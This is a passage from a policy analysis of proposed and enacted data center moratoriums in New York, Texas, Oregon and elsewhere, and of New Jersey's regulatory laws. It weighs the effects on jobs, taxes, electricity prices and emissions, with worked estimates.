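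Under the host community program, a new large data center would pay for heat pumps, solar panels, batteries and efficient water heaters in local homes. It would also pay for local infrastructure, such as broadband and drinking water systems, and for measures to prevent water problems. The PSC would set the amounts after hearing from residents and would have to give priority to low- and moderate-income households.

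The program could be generous to a small town without costing the developer much. The Town of Alabama, where Stream wants to build, has fewer than 2,000 residents and perhaps 700 homes. Heat pumps for every home, at $20,000 each, would cost $14 million. By comparison, the county had awarded Stream's first proposal $472 million in tax breaks.

The definition of a host community is too narrow because it includes only a city, town or village that contains at least part of the proposed site. The Tonawanda Seneca Nation borders the STAMP site but contains none of it and isn't a city, town or village, so its members would have no claim on the program. Neither would residents of a neighboring town, even if they lived closer to the data center's fans than anyone in the host town.

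The infrastructure list also includes "large data center noise mitigation measures" and pollution control at the center itself. A developer could argue that a sound wall around its own cooling equipment counts as a community benefit. The PSC could prevent this by requiring those measures in addition to the community's share.

### Wages, training and steel

The labor rules apply to the construction of any data center of 5 MW or more, and to expansions that bring a center to that size. Builders must pay prevailing wages unless they have a project labor agreement, a contract signed with construction unions before work starts. They must also use apprentices or, in trades without apprenticeships, other training. Prevailing wages also apply to building service work, such as cleaning and security.

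All the iron and steel must be made in the United States, from the first melting to the final coating. The bill allows no exceptions, though similar laws often allow them when American steel is unavailable or far more expensive. The rule covers construction materials, so it shouldn't affect the chips, most of which come from Asia.

### The unions' objection

These provisions didn't win over the construction unions. Mattera said union leaders had called him because they feared losing tens of thousands of jobs under the bill. He pressed Gonzalez to name the people she had consulted and asked about Gary LaBarbera, the head of the state's building trades council. Gonzalez replied that legislative leaders had been in touch with LaBarbera and that she had spoken to the pipe trades and building trades herself. She said the labor rules reflected what the unions had asked for, but that the unions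 still opposed the bill "as they would any construction moratorium".

This account fits the position of Ed Nadeau of the Pipe Trades Association, who objected only to the freeze.

Gonzalez argued that the jobs would still be there in a year, because technology companies want data centers close to their users so that their products respond faster. This argument is weak for AI data centers. Light takes only a few thousandths of a second to travel through fiber from Virginia to New York, while a chatbot often needs several seconds to write its answer. Gonzalez herself noted that most ChatGPT answers now come from Virginia. Being close to users matters even less for training a model. If developers come back after a year, it will more likely be for New York's power, land and cool climate.

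She made a better point when she told Inside Climate News that data centers create few jobs for the money that goes into them. The outlet cites a New York Focus report that a $77 million subsidy for one center near the New Jersey border had produced one permanent job. But Mattera and Nadeau were mostly talking about construction jobs, which are temporary but far more numerous.

Mattera also predicted that the one-year freeze would lead to another, and then another. Gonzalez didn't rule that out. She said she didn't know what the state would need after a year because she hadn't seen the results of the study. Her answer gives investors a reason to doubt that the freeze will last only a year.

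### The business objections

Business groups disliked the bill's lasting requirements at least as much as the freeze. Ken Pokalsky of the Business Council wrote in a memo that the bill's "expansive and unworkable mandates" would seriously harm economic development. Some of the details support him, particularly the exclusion of nuclear power and a steel rule that has no exceptions. Shortening the freeze from three years to one did not address those complaints, and the same compromise added the mandates.

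Smythe Anderson of the Digital Power Network, which represents bitcoin miners and other digital infrastructure companies, argued that projects of this size already go through many permitting reviews. Individual projects do, but that doesn't address Gonzalez's concern about their combined effect. She told the Senate that the state doesn't have a list of where all its data centers are.

Borrello blamed the shortage of power on the state, which he said had shut down power plants and wasted billions of dollars on renewable energy. He is partly right, because plant retirements are one cause of the shortage NYISO forecasts. But whoever caused it, a shortage is a reason to be careful about adding large new users.

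### Who speaks for local government

Masse called the moratorium an attempt "to thwart home rule and local decision making". Mattera went further and wrongly told the Senate that the bill "supersedes all local laws". The three-year bill would have frozen local approvals, but the one-year bill leaves them alone, as Gonzalez pointed out. She also noted that local development agencies could keep negotiating with companies.

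A town that wants a data center would still have less local control, because the project couldn't be built without DEC's permits. Borrello, who spent ten years in county government, said he sided with local governments on the question.

Other local officials have had trouble dealing with developers on their own. William Rivera, the supervisor of the town of Oneonta, told Inside Climate News that many local governments struggle to get basic information about projects. His town passed its own 12-month moratorium in May after a company called Eco-Yotta sought to rezone more than 150 acres of farmland. Some developers elsewhere have persuaded officials to sign nondisclosure agreements.

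Under the bill, the developer's notice of the required local hearing would have to explain the project's expected energy use, water use and wastewater, and list every state and local incentive the developer has received or applied for. This is one of the bill's most useful provisions, and it would cost developers very little.

Helming asked what would happen if DEC didn't finish its study on time. Gonzalez agreed that the schedule was "aggressive" and said legislators would have to follow up with the agency. Such follow-up isn't much of a safeguard, since DEC missed its deadline on cryptocurrency by more than a year.

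### Why Hochul issued her own order

Hochul had shown little enthusiasm for a statewide pause. In late May she said municipalities should decide, according to a Politico report cited by Inside Climate News. On June 3, the day before the vote, she moved closer to the sponsors' position, saying "the status quo can't continue". She wanted communities to gain more from data centers and wouldn't comment on the bill until it passed.

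Hochul immediately faced pressure to sign the bill. On June 5, State Senator Jeremy Zellner held an event on River Road in the Buffalo area to urge her to do so as soon as possible, BTPM's *Lawmakers urge Hochul to sign one-year data center moratorium* (2026) reports.

Hochul signed the executive order in Brooklyn on July 14. "Progress shouldn't arrive with a higher utility bill," she said, also citing water supplies and noise, according to King (2026), in *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium*. The order aims to protect the environment and the energy grid, according to Associated Press' *New York to impose the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers* (2026). CBS News' *New York enacts country's first statewide moratorium on data centers* reports that the pause would give officials time to write guidelines.

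Those reasons for a pause also applied to the bill, but the order let the governor set the threshold at 50 MW instead of 20, choose her own exemptions and change the terms later. It also let her put off a decision on the renewable shares and the other duties that business groups opposed.

The election was probably a factor too. Bloomberg Government's *New York Lawmakers on Track to Halt Data Center Construction* (2026) reported in June that Democrats had acknowledged a need to address voters' concerns about data centers before November. Hochul signed the order 16 weeks before election day. The order let her campaign as the first governor to impose a statewide pause, while the construction unions and the Business Council could still hope she would veto or weaken the bill.

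### The sponsors' response

The sponsors didn't accept the order as a substitute. Kelles argued that it only told agencies to consider protections that the bill would require. Two weeks later, Democratic legislators and environmental groups were still pushing for rules of their own (French, 2026, *NY Democratic lawmakers, environmental groups continue push for data center rules*).

Governor Hochul can use an executive order to tell state agencies how to use the powers they already have. But only the legislature can require prevailing wages on private construction, restrict which steel a developer buys or impose the bill's renewable shares.

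Because of the order, the bill's freeze now adds little for most projects of 50 MW or more, but none of the lasting duties would become law without the bill.

### From September to the December rally

The bill made no visible progress over the summer. A September 8 copy of PolicyRisk's page still listed the Senate's return of the bill to the Assembly on June 4 as the last action. On September 2, data center curbs topped Hughes's list of bills awaiting action, and Hochul described a long process for deciding which bills to take up first.

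Much of the campaign then turned to the PSC's review. The October 28 rally and the November 4 joint letter both concerned the scope of the study Hochul had ordered. But the campaigns over the review and for the bill support each other, because a weak study under the order would strengthen the argument for the bill, which would have DEC do its own study.

On December 2, a month after Hochul won re-election, Gonzalez spoke at another rally. Dalban reports that lawmakers said the existing moratorium didn't go far enough, and that many upstate residents and environmental advocates wanted the governor to sign the bill. Two days later Hochul published the op-ed that Earthjustice took as a sign that she would.

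### The bill's status and the year-end deadline

As of December 2, 2026, the date of the latest report on the bill's status, the legislature had apparently not delivered it to Governor Hochul, and she had not signed, amended or vetoed it.

A six-month wait is long but normal in New York. After both houses pass a bill, legislative leaders choose when to deliver it to the governor, usually in consultation with her office. She then has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto it. For example, she would have until December 30 to act on a bill delivered on Friday, December 18. If she does neither while the legislature is still formally in session, the bill becomes law without her signature.

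The deadline falls at the end of December because the legislature's two-year term ends then, and leaders have to deliver the remaining bills first. But if they deliver the data center bill in the last days of December, the decision could come in January. The governor has 30 days to act after the legislature's final adjournment, and a bill she doesn't sign in that time dies. Hochul vetoed the Grieving Families Act, for example, on January 30, 2023, after the legislature had passed it in June 2022.

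The legislature could override a veto with two-thirds of the members of each house, or 42 senators and 100 Assembly members. In June, the bill received 43 votes in the Senate and 102 in the Assembly, slightly more than needed. But overrides are rare in New York, and some members who voted for the bill might not want to defy a governor of their own party. Legislators would also have to return to Albany before the term ended, or the sponsors would have to introduce a new bill.

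Hochul could also sign the bill on the condition that the legislature change it. New York governors often negotiate these changes, known as chapter amendments, in December, and the legislature passes them early the next year. Hochul did this with the RAISE Act, a law on the safety of advanced AI models, which she signed in December 2025 after the sponsors agreed to rewrite much of it. The most likely changes to the data center bill are a threshold of 50 MW to match her order and a renewable requirement that counts nuclear power. Raising the threshold would remove the freeze for projects between 20 and 50 MW, the ones her order doesn't already cover.

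## What a pause costs New York and whether data centers move elsewhere

A pause would cost New York little if developers wait for it to end, but far more if they build elsewhere. Much of the case against the pause depends on opponents' prediction that developers will leave.

### The case against a pause

In May, 21 organizations, including the Business Council, builders, technology groups and the utility National Grid, signed a letter against the three-year bill. They argue in the Capital Region Chamber's *Memo in Opposition to S9144 A10141 data center moratorium* (2026) that telemedicine, finance, online shopping and government services all depend on data centers, so the state should plan for enough of them. These services do depend on data centers, but New Yorkers can use one in Virginia without noticing, so the argument supports building data centers in general more than building them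 in New York.

The signers also point out that computing output rose 550 percent between 2010 and 2018 while data centers' electricity use rose only 6 percent. Electricity use began growing much faster with the AI boom. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimates that data centers nationwide used about 76 million MWh in 2018 and 176 million in 2023.

A stronger objection is that the loss could be permanent. Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *State Bill of Shame* (2026) argues that supply chains follow large facilities, so investment that goes to another state is hard to win back. If so, New York could lose many later projects even if the pause lasted only one year.

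The uncertainty could also outlast the pause. Gonzalez wouldn't rule out another freeze, and the one-year bill's lasting requirements would still apply. The law firm Cuddy & Feder expects that bill to make siting and building most data centers "extraordinarily difficult."

Business groups and unions made similar arguments against Hochul's order. Stacey Sikes of the Long Island Association said "investment and innovation will locate elsewhere" (Hughes and Chayes, 2026, *Business groups say Hochul's pause on data centers could hurt New York*). Mark McManus, who leads the national plumbers' and pipefitters' union, wanted guardrails instead of a halt. One building expert said the order "sends a hell of a message" (Thibault, 2026, *New York contractors decry state’s data center moratorium, the nation’s first*).

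Host communities are divided. Genesee County's development agency wants the Stream project at STAMP, while most of Lansing's town board was leaning toward a ban. Small business owners who backed the three-year bill said data centers threaten their businesses, especially in tourist and farming areas, according to Food & Water Watch's *Nearly 500 NY Small Businesses Back Statewide Moratorium on AI Data Centers* (2026).

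### Construction work and permanent jobs

The Taxpayers Protection Alliance says the industry pays blue-collar workers more than $200,000 a year, but it gives no source. Some electricians who travel and work long overtime may well earn that much, but the median American electrician earned about $62,000 in 2024.

The unions have a stronger case about the amount of work. Virginia's legislative research commission found that a typical 250,000-square-foot data center takes 12 to 18 months to build, with about 1,500 workers on site at the peak, and then employs about 50 people. If the average construction workforce is half the peak, 15 months of building provides about 940 job-years (a job-year is one person's work for a year). The 50 permanent workers would take almost 19 years to do the same amount of work. Critics who count only permanent jobs leave out roughly half the work over that period.

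Alan Marzullo, who runs IBEW Local 43, an electricians' union local in Central New York, argues in its *Opposition to Proposed Data Center Moratorium Legislation* that the substations, power lines and batteries data centers need also provide years of construction work and long-term utility jobs. But if other customers pay for that equipment through their bills, they have less to spend on other things, which reduces employment elsewhere.

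If the developer stays, a pause only postpones the construction work. Many electricians would also have other work in the meantime. Marzullo's members work in the same region as Micron's $100 billion chip campus, where crews poured the foundation in July, according to Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026). A delay would hurt more in places without a similar project.

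Marzullo also warns that a moratorium encourages developers to rush to build before it takes effect. The one-year bill creates this incentive because it exempts any project that has started construction by the time the governor signs it.

### What the Stream project would bring in

Supporters of a pause reply that data centers get large subsidies for few permanent jobs. The $77 million subsidy that produced one job near the New Jersey border is an extreme case. Stream's first proposal at STAMP allows a fuller comparison of subsidies and jobs.

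In 2025 Stream applied to the county's development agency for help with a $6.3 billion, 900,000-square-foot data center that would employ 122 people. The agency awarded $472 million in tax breaks, mostly on sales tax. Scaling Virginia's figures by floor area, building the data center would take about 3,400 job-years of work.

The estimates below assume average pay of $100,000 for construction workers and $90,000 for permanent staff, of which 5 percent goes to state income tax. They also assume, for illustration, that local governments would receive $10 million a year.

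| Over 20 years | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Tax breaks | $472 million |
| Tax breaks per permanent job | $3.9 million |
| Construction work | 3,400 job-years |
| Permanent work | 2,440 job-years |
| Tax breaks per job-year | $81,000 |
| State income tax from workers | $28 million |
| Payments to local governments | $200 million |

Counting construction makes the subsidy look much less extreme, but $81,000 is still most of a year's pay. The center would bring in $228 million, less than half the value of the tax breaks. Virginia's commission also found that the state recovered only about half the cost of its data center exemption.

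But the tax breaks are a loss only if Stream would have come without them. If it would have gone to another state, New York gave up nothing it could have collected, and the $228 million is a gain. The break-even point is:

$228 million ÷ ($228 million + $472 million) = about 33 percent

If there was more than a one-in-three chance that Stream would have come without the tax breaks, New York would have done better on average to refuse them. Nobody outside the company can know that chance. Bisnow cites a report that ranks New York's commercial electricity rates second-highest in North America, so developers may need persuading. But large sites near high-voltage lines are hard to find, and STAMP offers one.

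Upstate towns also shouldn't expect the tax revenue that some Virginia counties get from data centers. Most of the money spent on an AI data center goes into equipment. Those counties can tax the computers inside, while New York's property tax covers only land and buildings.

On these figures, a one-year delay would cost state and local governments about $10.5 million, while losing the center for good would cost $228 million. Hochul wants to repeal the sales tax exemptions for data centers, according to Bisnow. The state would then collect much more tax from each new center, but fewer might come.

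### New York's share of the national buildout

New York has about 3 percent of the country's data centers. *New York Assembly Approves One Year Pause on Large Data Centers* (Casper, 2026) reports 132 in the state, mostly in Manhattan and Buffalo, out of roughly 4,000 nationally. The state's share of data center electricity use is similar. The Electric Power Research Institute estimated that New York's data centers used about 4 million MWh in 2023, out of 152 million nationally.

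New York's share of planned capacity is probably smaller. The research firm SemiAnalysis says that large users across the country have requested more than a terawatt (1,000 GW), and that the vast majority of these requests are highly speculative. New York's data center requests total nearly 12 GW, about 1 percent of the national total.

NYISO's ten-year reliability study is a better guide to what developers will build, and it includes 1.7 GW of new data centers in New York over the decade. *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan* (Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen, 2026) forecasts that the country will add 62.2 GW in 2028 alone, or about 1.7 GW every ten days.

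That forecast may be too high. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reports nearly 6 GW of additions in 2025. But even if the country added only 6 GW a year for the next decade, New York would account for less than 3 percent of the new capacity.

Bisnow values New York's data center pipeline at $10 billion and says much of it is at an early stage. A data center costs roughly $10 million per megawatt, excluding computers, so $10 billion would pay for about 1 GW. That is much closer to NYISO's 1.7 GW than to the 12 GW in the queue, and it is a more realistic measure of what the state could lose.

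### Whether developers have left

The developers of New York's two most contested projects have so far stayed. TeraWulf said the order didn't change its expectations for Lansing, and Stream still plans to buy land at STAMP. This is weak evidence that developers will stay, because companies have good reason to sound committed while they negotiate. It also doesn't account for developers who decide not to propose projects in New York at all.

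National evidence suggests that local pauses have delayed little planned data center capacity. In September, SemiAnalysis estimated that only 1.5 GW of the roughly 20 GW planned in areas with local restrictions faced a delay, according to Barkin and colleagues. Most of the other projects either had legal protection or wouldn't need the affected approval until after the pause. By October the estimate had risen to about 2.3 of 21 GW, across three projects, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*.

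A statewide pause could have more effect because a developer can't avoid it by moving to the next county. The October estimate also leaves out Texas, where the state itself has frozen permits. New York's order is less than five months old, and most of the projects it covers were years from opening, so it is too early to rule out an exodus.

### What changes when a data center moves

If a data center goes to another state, New York households avoid any price increase it would have caused but lose its contribution to the grid's fixed costs. In the earlier example of a 200 MW center, a typical home would lose a saving of $10.50 a year if power were plentiful and avoid an increase of $21 a year if power were scarce.

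The effect on New York's electricity bills also depends on where the data centers go. A data center in Pennsylvania could still raise New York's electricity prices because the two grids trade power. Texas's main grid is almost separate from other US grids, so a data center there would affect New York bills mainly through the price of natural gas. That effect would be tiny, because even if gas plants supplied all the power for 1.7 GW of data centers, they would burn about 0.3 percent of the gas the country produces.

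Marzullo argues that a pause would push data centers to states that rely more on fossil fuels. Upstate power is, on average, much cleaner than the national mix, which supports this argument. But for several years, gas plants would probably supply much of the extra power for a new center in New York. If gas plants also supplied it in the other state, the move would hardly change national emissions.

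The table shows three possibilities for 1.7 GW of data centers running constantly:

| Extra power in New York | Extra power in the other state | Effect of the move per year |
|---|---|---|
| Gas | Gas | Little change |
| Gas | Half gas, half coal | 4.2 million more metric tons of CO2 |
| New renewables | Gas | 6.4 million more metric tons of CO2 |

The increase is therefore largest when New York would have required new clean power and the developer leaves to avoid paying for it. Strict rules reduce emissions only if enough developers accept them. On-site generation could make the emissions from a move somewhat worse, because small gas turbines often burn more fuel per megawatt-hour than large power plants. SemiAnalysis expects on-site generation to power well over half of new American data centers from 2028.

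Moving a data center to another state delays it but otherwise changes the country's total computing capacity very little. Losing a New York site matters more if AI companies are short of sites with enough power than if they are short of chips, which they can install elsewhere. At 2 kilowatts per chip, 1.7 GW could run about 850,000 chips. That is a lot of computing, but a small part of what the country is adding.

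New York's pause alone is too small to slow AI development noticeably. The effect would be larger if many states paused at once, because developers would have fewer places to go.

Opponents disagree about whether the pause would slow AI development. Sikes said the global AI race "will not pause for New York". The Taxpayers Protection Alliance predicts both that computing will move elsewhere and that technology will develop more slowly. Both could happen to some extent, but AI development would slow less if more computing moved. Gonzalez has defended the pause mainly as a way to protect water, the grid and utility bills, and has argued that a year would hardly delay developers.

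### Pauses in other states

Maine's legislature approved what would have been the first statewide pause, an 18-month moratorium, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it in April. Mills had wanted an exemption for a project at a former paper mill in Jay, where local support was strong. An exemption like that is one way to limit the losses to a town that wants a data center, although other towns would soon ask for their own.

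By July, 14 state legislatures had considered bills to restrict new data centers, according to *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (2026) by Data Center Watch, which tracks opposition to the industry. The law firm Linklaters counted more than 300 data center bills of all kinds in over 30 states.

Texas and Oregon have adopted statewide pauses since New York did. On August 3, Texas Governor Greg Abbott halted new data center connections to the state's main grid. On September 21, he told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits for data centers until two audits of their power use, water use and tax breaks were complete (Cobler, 2026, *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers*). Less than a year earlier, Abbott had wanted Texas to become an "epicenter of AI development".

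It isn't clear how strictly Texas has applied the freeze. Two watchdog groups counted 35 permitting actions in the weeks after Abbott's order (Baddour, 2026, *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott's Pause, Report Finds*). TCEQ, the state's environmental agency, said it was complying (Foxhall, 2026, *Watchdog group criticizes TCEQ for advancing data center permits*). New York could have similar disputes, since DEC has to decide which applications the order covers.

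Abbott lost the November election to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who wants a moratorium until the legislature passes new protections and ends the industry's tax incentives. The next regular session runs from January 12 to May 31, 2027. Barkin and colleagues calculate that the permit freeze would last about eight months if it ran through the session and close to a year if it ran until new laws took effect. They expect Texas to add about 18 GW in 2028, which is nearly 30 percent of the country's new capacity that year and more than ten times what NYISO's study includes for New York over a decade.

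Oregon had already frozen data center development on state land. On October 9 it also stopped issuing air and water-discharge permits for data centers, until July 1, 2027.

These pauses weaken the argument that other states will gain what New York loses. In July, AlleyWatch's *New York Just Declared War on the Future* (2026) predicted that companies would build in Virginia, Texas, Georgia or overseas instead. Texas now has its own freeze, and Georgia has elected a governor who called for a pause. Developers can still turn to Virginia, which remains more open.

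Other states may also pause data centers. In 12 states, including Maine, Michigan and Ohio, the winning or leading candidate for governor had called for a pause, according to The Information's *Blue Wave Could Engulf Data Center Industry*. The 12 include New York, where Hochul already has one in force. New Hampshire's Kelly Ayotte, a Republican, has proposed a pause in the state's 2027 budget, according to Data Center Watch's *Support for Data Center Regulation Gains Ground in 2026 Midterm Elections* (2026).

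Some governments now restrict data centers before anyone has proposed one, according to Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026). Developers therefore can't avoid political uncertainty just by choosing a place without an active dispute.

### Proposals in Congress

A national pause would leave developers no other state to move to. Senator Bernie Sanders called for one in December 2025, partly to slow AI down, saying it would give democracy "a chance to catch up." In March 2026 he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to halt construction of new AI data centers until Congress passes national safeguards.

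The federal bill has little chance of becoming law soon, even though Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. Data Center Watch found that 61 of the 393 congressional winners it analyzed support a ban or moratorium at some level of government. Of those 61, 57 won seats in the House, where a majority is 218. President Trump could also veto the bill.

Congress is more likely to regulate the industry's costs. Both parties support measures on electricity and infrastructure costs. Data Center Watch counts votes for one such bill, the Ratepayer Protection Act, as support for regulation. Trump's proposed override of state AI rules poses little threat to state pauses.

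### What the elections could mean for construction

Technology analysts expected the Democratic victories to slow data center construction, according to CBS News' *Midterm elections could zap the data center buildout, experts say*. *Democrat wins will slow data center construction* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that three of the newly elected Democratic governors had promised to reexamine the industry's expansion.

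State pauses would probably not delay most of the projects due in 2027. Barkin and colleagues found that about three-quarters of the 33.8 GW planned for that year in the top 20 states was already under construction. For 2028, they estimated that states with roughly 30 GW of planned capacity would face a pause if every candidate who supported one won. The amount delayed would depend on which permits each project still needs. If state pauses delayed the same share as local ones, about 11 percent, they would delay 3.3 GW. The figure could be higher because state pauses can also block permits for on-site power plants.

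Barkin and colleagues were less concerned about candidates who wanted conditions instead of a pause, because a developer can pay for a grid upgrade or change a cooling system and keep building. New York's Business Council objected at least as much to the one-year bill's lasting conditions as to its pause. Electricity prices may explain the difference, since developers are less able to absorb new costs where power is already expensive.

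## New Jersey's choice of rules over a moratorium

Governor Mikie Sherrill has signed five laws on electricity costs and data centers since the New Jersey coalition asked for a halt, but she has refused to stop construction. By late October, 122 of the state's 564 municipalities had banned or restricted data centers on their own.

### What the coalition asked for

The coalition's letter is dated May 13, 2026, and the groups submitted it the next day. The copy that Food & Water Watch (2026) published lists 64 signatories. Jaclyn Rhoads of the Pinelands Alliance, which works to protect the forests and wetlands of southern New Jersey, signed first. The others include the state's ACLU and League of Women Voters, two locals of the Communications Workers of America, and dozens of small groups. One person signed for three organizations, so the coalition is slightly narrower than 64 separate signatories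 would be.

The groups asked Sherrill to use her emergency powers to halt the approval and construction of new data centers that use at least 20 MW, the same threshold as in New York's bills. They wanted the halt to last until laws or regulations made data centers pay their full costs, protected water and the environment, removed duplicate projects from demand forecasts, ended state subsidies, and required renewable power, public hearings, and regular reports and audits.

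The letter sets no minimum or maximum length for the moratorium. Knapp (2026) reported in *Sherrill unveils statewide plan to regulate data centers in New Jersey* that the groups wanted a three-year moratorium, but that figure comes from a separate petition, which had nearly 7,500 signatures when the groups sent the letter, according to Pinelands Alliance's *60 Groups to Governor Sherrill* (2026). An open-ended halt could have lasted a long time, because New Jersey doesn't fully control one of the seven conditions, which depends on a demand forecast made by PJM, the regional grid operator.

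Some of the letter's numbers are too high. It says a 100 MW data center uses about 528,000 gallons of water a day, as much as 6,500 homes. That works out to only 81 gallons per home. At the more typical 300 gallons, the center would use as much water as 1,760 homes.

The letter also says that 2,299 MW of data center growth would add 13 million metric tons of greenhouse gases a year. If the centers ran at full power all year, they would use 20.1 million MWh:

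13 million metric tons ÷ 20.1 million MWh = about 650 kg per MWh

Gas plants emit about 430 kg per MWh, so the groups must have assumed that coal would supply more than a third of the extra power. This is possible in a region that still burns coal, but if gas supplied all the extra power, the total would be under 9 million metric tons.

### What the 65 percent poll measured

The groups cited a poll in which 65 percent of registered voters favored a ban on new data centers until more power plants can be built. FDU Poll's *Voters Support Anything to Bring Down Prices* reports support of 69 percent among Democrats and 61 percent among Republicans. Fairleigh Dickinson University surveyed 805 registered voters by phone and text message between March 20 and 28, 2026, with a margin of error of 3.9 percentage points, adjusted for weighting.

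Interviewers first told people that New Jersey generates less electricity than it uses, that new data centers are "thought to be vital" to the state's economic growth, and that lower supply and higher demand had raised bills. They then asked what the state should do and offered four options, of which people could choose as many as they liked. One was to "ban the construction of new data centers, until more power plants can be built". The others were to build gas, nuclear or renewable plants.

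The introduction included an argument for data centers, but also a statement, just before the question about a ban, that the centers had helped raise respondents' bills. The question didn't specify a minimum size for the data centers or a length for the ban. The International Union of Operating Engineers, whose members work in construction, sponsored these questions, although the university says it alone wrote them.

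The result supports a temporary halt more than the letter's conditions. New gas plants were the most popular option, at 76 percent, but the coalition wanted data centers to use renewable energy. The 65 percent would include any voters who wanted the ban lifted as soon as a gas plant opened.

Rules may be more popular than a ban. Stockton Poll's *Most N.J. Voters Would Support Local Data Center Bans* reports that 84 percent of voters supported making data centers supply their own new power. According to Knapp, 56 percent in the same university's polling would support a ban in their own town.

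### Whether emergency powers fit

New Jersey's main emergency law is the Civilian Defense and Disaster Control Act of 1942. In an emergency, it lets the governor issue orders that bind local governments and private parties as well as state agencies. The coalition needed that broader power because, with an ordinary executive order like Hochul's, Sherrill could tell the state Department of Environmental Protection (DEP) to hold permits but couldn't stop a town planning board from approving a project.

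Sherrill had given the coalition an opportunity. On her first day in office, she declared the cost of electricity an emergency and named data centers in her orders as a significant cause. She also froze utility rate increases.

But the act defines a disaster as an "unusual incident" that endangers people's health, safety or resources, and a price increase that has built up over several years doesn't fit that definition well. In *Worthington v. Fauver* (1982), the state's highest court let Governor Brendan Byrne use the act to move state prisoners into county jails, but it required emergency orders to be closely tailored to the size of the emergency. In *County of Gloucester v. State* (1993), the court ended the use of those orders after about 12 years because prison overcrowding was no longer the kind of sudden problem the act was meant for. An open-ended halt to every data center of 20 MW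 or more would be hard to defend under these rulings, though a short one would have a better chance.

The coalition's best evidence is that earlier governors ordered similar halts. The letter describes four:

| Governor and year | What the order stopped or limited | Until when |
|---|---|---|
| Brendan Byrne, 1979 | New development in the Pinelands | A new commission finished its plan |
| Thomas Kean, 1987 | Development in freshwater wetlands | A protective law passed, or 18 months |
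| Jim Florio, 1990 | DEP approval of solid waste plans | A task force's recommendations took effect |
| Christie Whitman, 2000 | Approval of wastewater plans | The state replaced its planning rules |

The letter doesn't identify which of these orders relied on emergency powers. Florio and Whitman restrained a state process, as Hochul did. Byrne and Kean went further but protected particular kinds of land. None of the four stopped an industry statewide over its effect on prices.

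Kean's order is the most useful model because it had a time limit and put pressure on a legislature that had failed to act for years. Kean signed the Freshwater Wetlands Protection Act on July 1, 1987, less than a month after issuing the order.

Tittel (2026), in *New Jersey's history of moratoriums*, counts at least 16 environmental moratoriums under ten governors since 1960. Tittel, a former director of the New Jersey Sierra Club who supports a data center moratorium, uses the word loosely, including permanent bans, such as the one on single-use plastics, and limits on sewer connections. The list also includes Governor Richard Hughes's 1962 emergency order against building on sand dunes, which is a poor precedent for a halt by emergency order because a court struck it down.

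### The May plan and the July laws

The governor's office didn't respond to a request for comment on the letter, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Dozens of N.J. organizations ask Gov. Sherrill to ban new data centers*. Under a plan Sherrill announced on May 27, data centers would help bring new clean energy online and pay toward grid upgrades, report their energy and water use, sign agreements that benefit their host communities, and use local workers at prevailing wages.

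The New Jersey Business & Industry Association took the plan as a sign that the industry was welcome in the state. Matt Smith of Food & Water Watch called the plan "entirely inadequate".

In early July Sherrill signed three bills, A796, A2757 and A5188. Earthjustice, quoting the New Jersey Monitor, describes what they do:

- **Data center rates:** The state must set rates for data centers through a separate process.
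- **Utility profits:** Utilities lose a bonus they had received for belonging to the regional grid.
- **Transmission:** Utilities need new state approvals before they build some types of transmission equipment.

The first law deals with the same problem as New York's proposed rate class. The law gives the Board of Public Utilities (BPU), New Jersey's counterpart to the PSC, a way to charge data centers for the equipment they need. The law can't undo a rise in PJM's capacity price, which every customer in the region pays.

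A pause would have kept new centers off the grid until the BPU set those rates. But regulators can usually apply a new rate to customers who are already connected, so connecting a center before the rates are set is less of a problem than building one on the wrong site.

The second law would save customers money even if nobody built another data center. Utilities earn a return on the money their shareholders invest, and federal regulators have typically added half a percentage point for companies that join a regional grid. Suppose a utility has $10 billion of transmission equipment and shareholders financed half of it:

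$5 billion × 0.5 percent = $25 million a year

Customers would save that amount each year without the bonus. A pause on data centers would not affect the bonus. The transmission law could also reduce bills by stopping projects that cost more than they are worth, though the savings will depend on how often the state rejects projects.

It is doubtful that the laws require data centers to bring new clean energy. *Sherrill acts on data centers. Critics want more* (Knapp, 2026) reports that the July rate law includes such a requirement. But on September 22, the New Jersey League of Conservation Voters, which supports the governor's approach, was still calling for legislation to require it (*NJ LCV Statement on Sherrill Administration Enforcement Action Against Vineland Data Center*, 2026). Sherrill's spokesperson also left clean energy out when he listed what the administration had delivered.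 If the law has such a requirement, it is probably weaker than the May plan suggested.

### The August laws

On August 27 Sherrill signed a law that requires data centers to report to the BPU every six months. They must give their total electricity use, how much of it goes to cooling and how much to computers, their peak daily water use, where the water comes from, and what on-site and backup power they have.

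New York's regulators would benefit from the same law. The three-year bill would give the state time to study the industry, but it doesn't require any reporting that would provide the data.

Ben Dziobek, who runs the youth-led Climate Revolution Action Network, objected that operators submit their own figures without an independent audit. The law also sets no limits on electricity or water use, and critics say the public won't be able to see some of the reports. These are real gaps, and the first reports will cover only centers already running, so they can't help a town decide on a new one.

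Another August law ended a tax credit program for data centers. Kahn (2026), in *Sherrill: 'Towns can make their own decision' on data centers*, puts the program at $500 million, while Hayes (2026), in *Nearly 100 NJ towns have banned data centers*, reports that Sherrill canceled $250 million in credits. Both could be right if the state had already committed half the money. Ending the credits at least partly met one of the coalition's seven conditions, and unlike a pause, it has no end date. Developers can still build, but without that subsidy.

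New Jersey carried out the community benefits part of the plan through guidance. State agencies now offer towns technical help and advice on negotiating with developers, according to the law firm Scarinci Hollenbeck. Under New York's one-year bill, the PSC would set what developers pay for local benefits, which would protect towns that are bad at bargaining.

### Why Sherrill left the decision to towns

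Sherrill told Politico's energy podcast in September that data centers are probably wrong for some towns and sensible for others. A town could accept one in an industrial park, for example, in return for a community center or money for its schools. Her spokesperson, Darwin Pham, said she had taken action "instead of doing a three-year study".

Some local officials who oppose data centers in their own towns agree with her. Chris Pollak, a Republican councilmember who introduced Jackson Township's ban, told Hayes that a statewide moratorium might be too aggressive because another community could want a data center. Daniel Croson, a Republican on Warren's township committee, disagreed and said anything short of a full moratorium would be too small a step.

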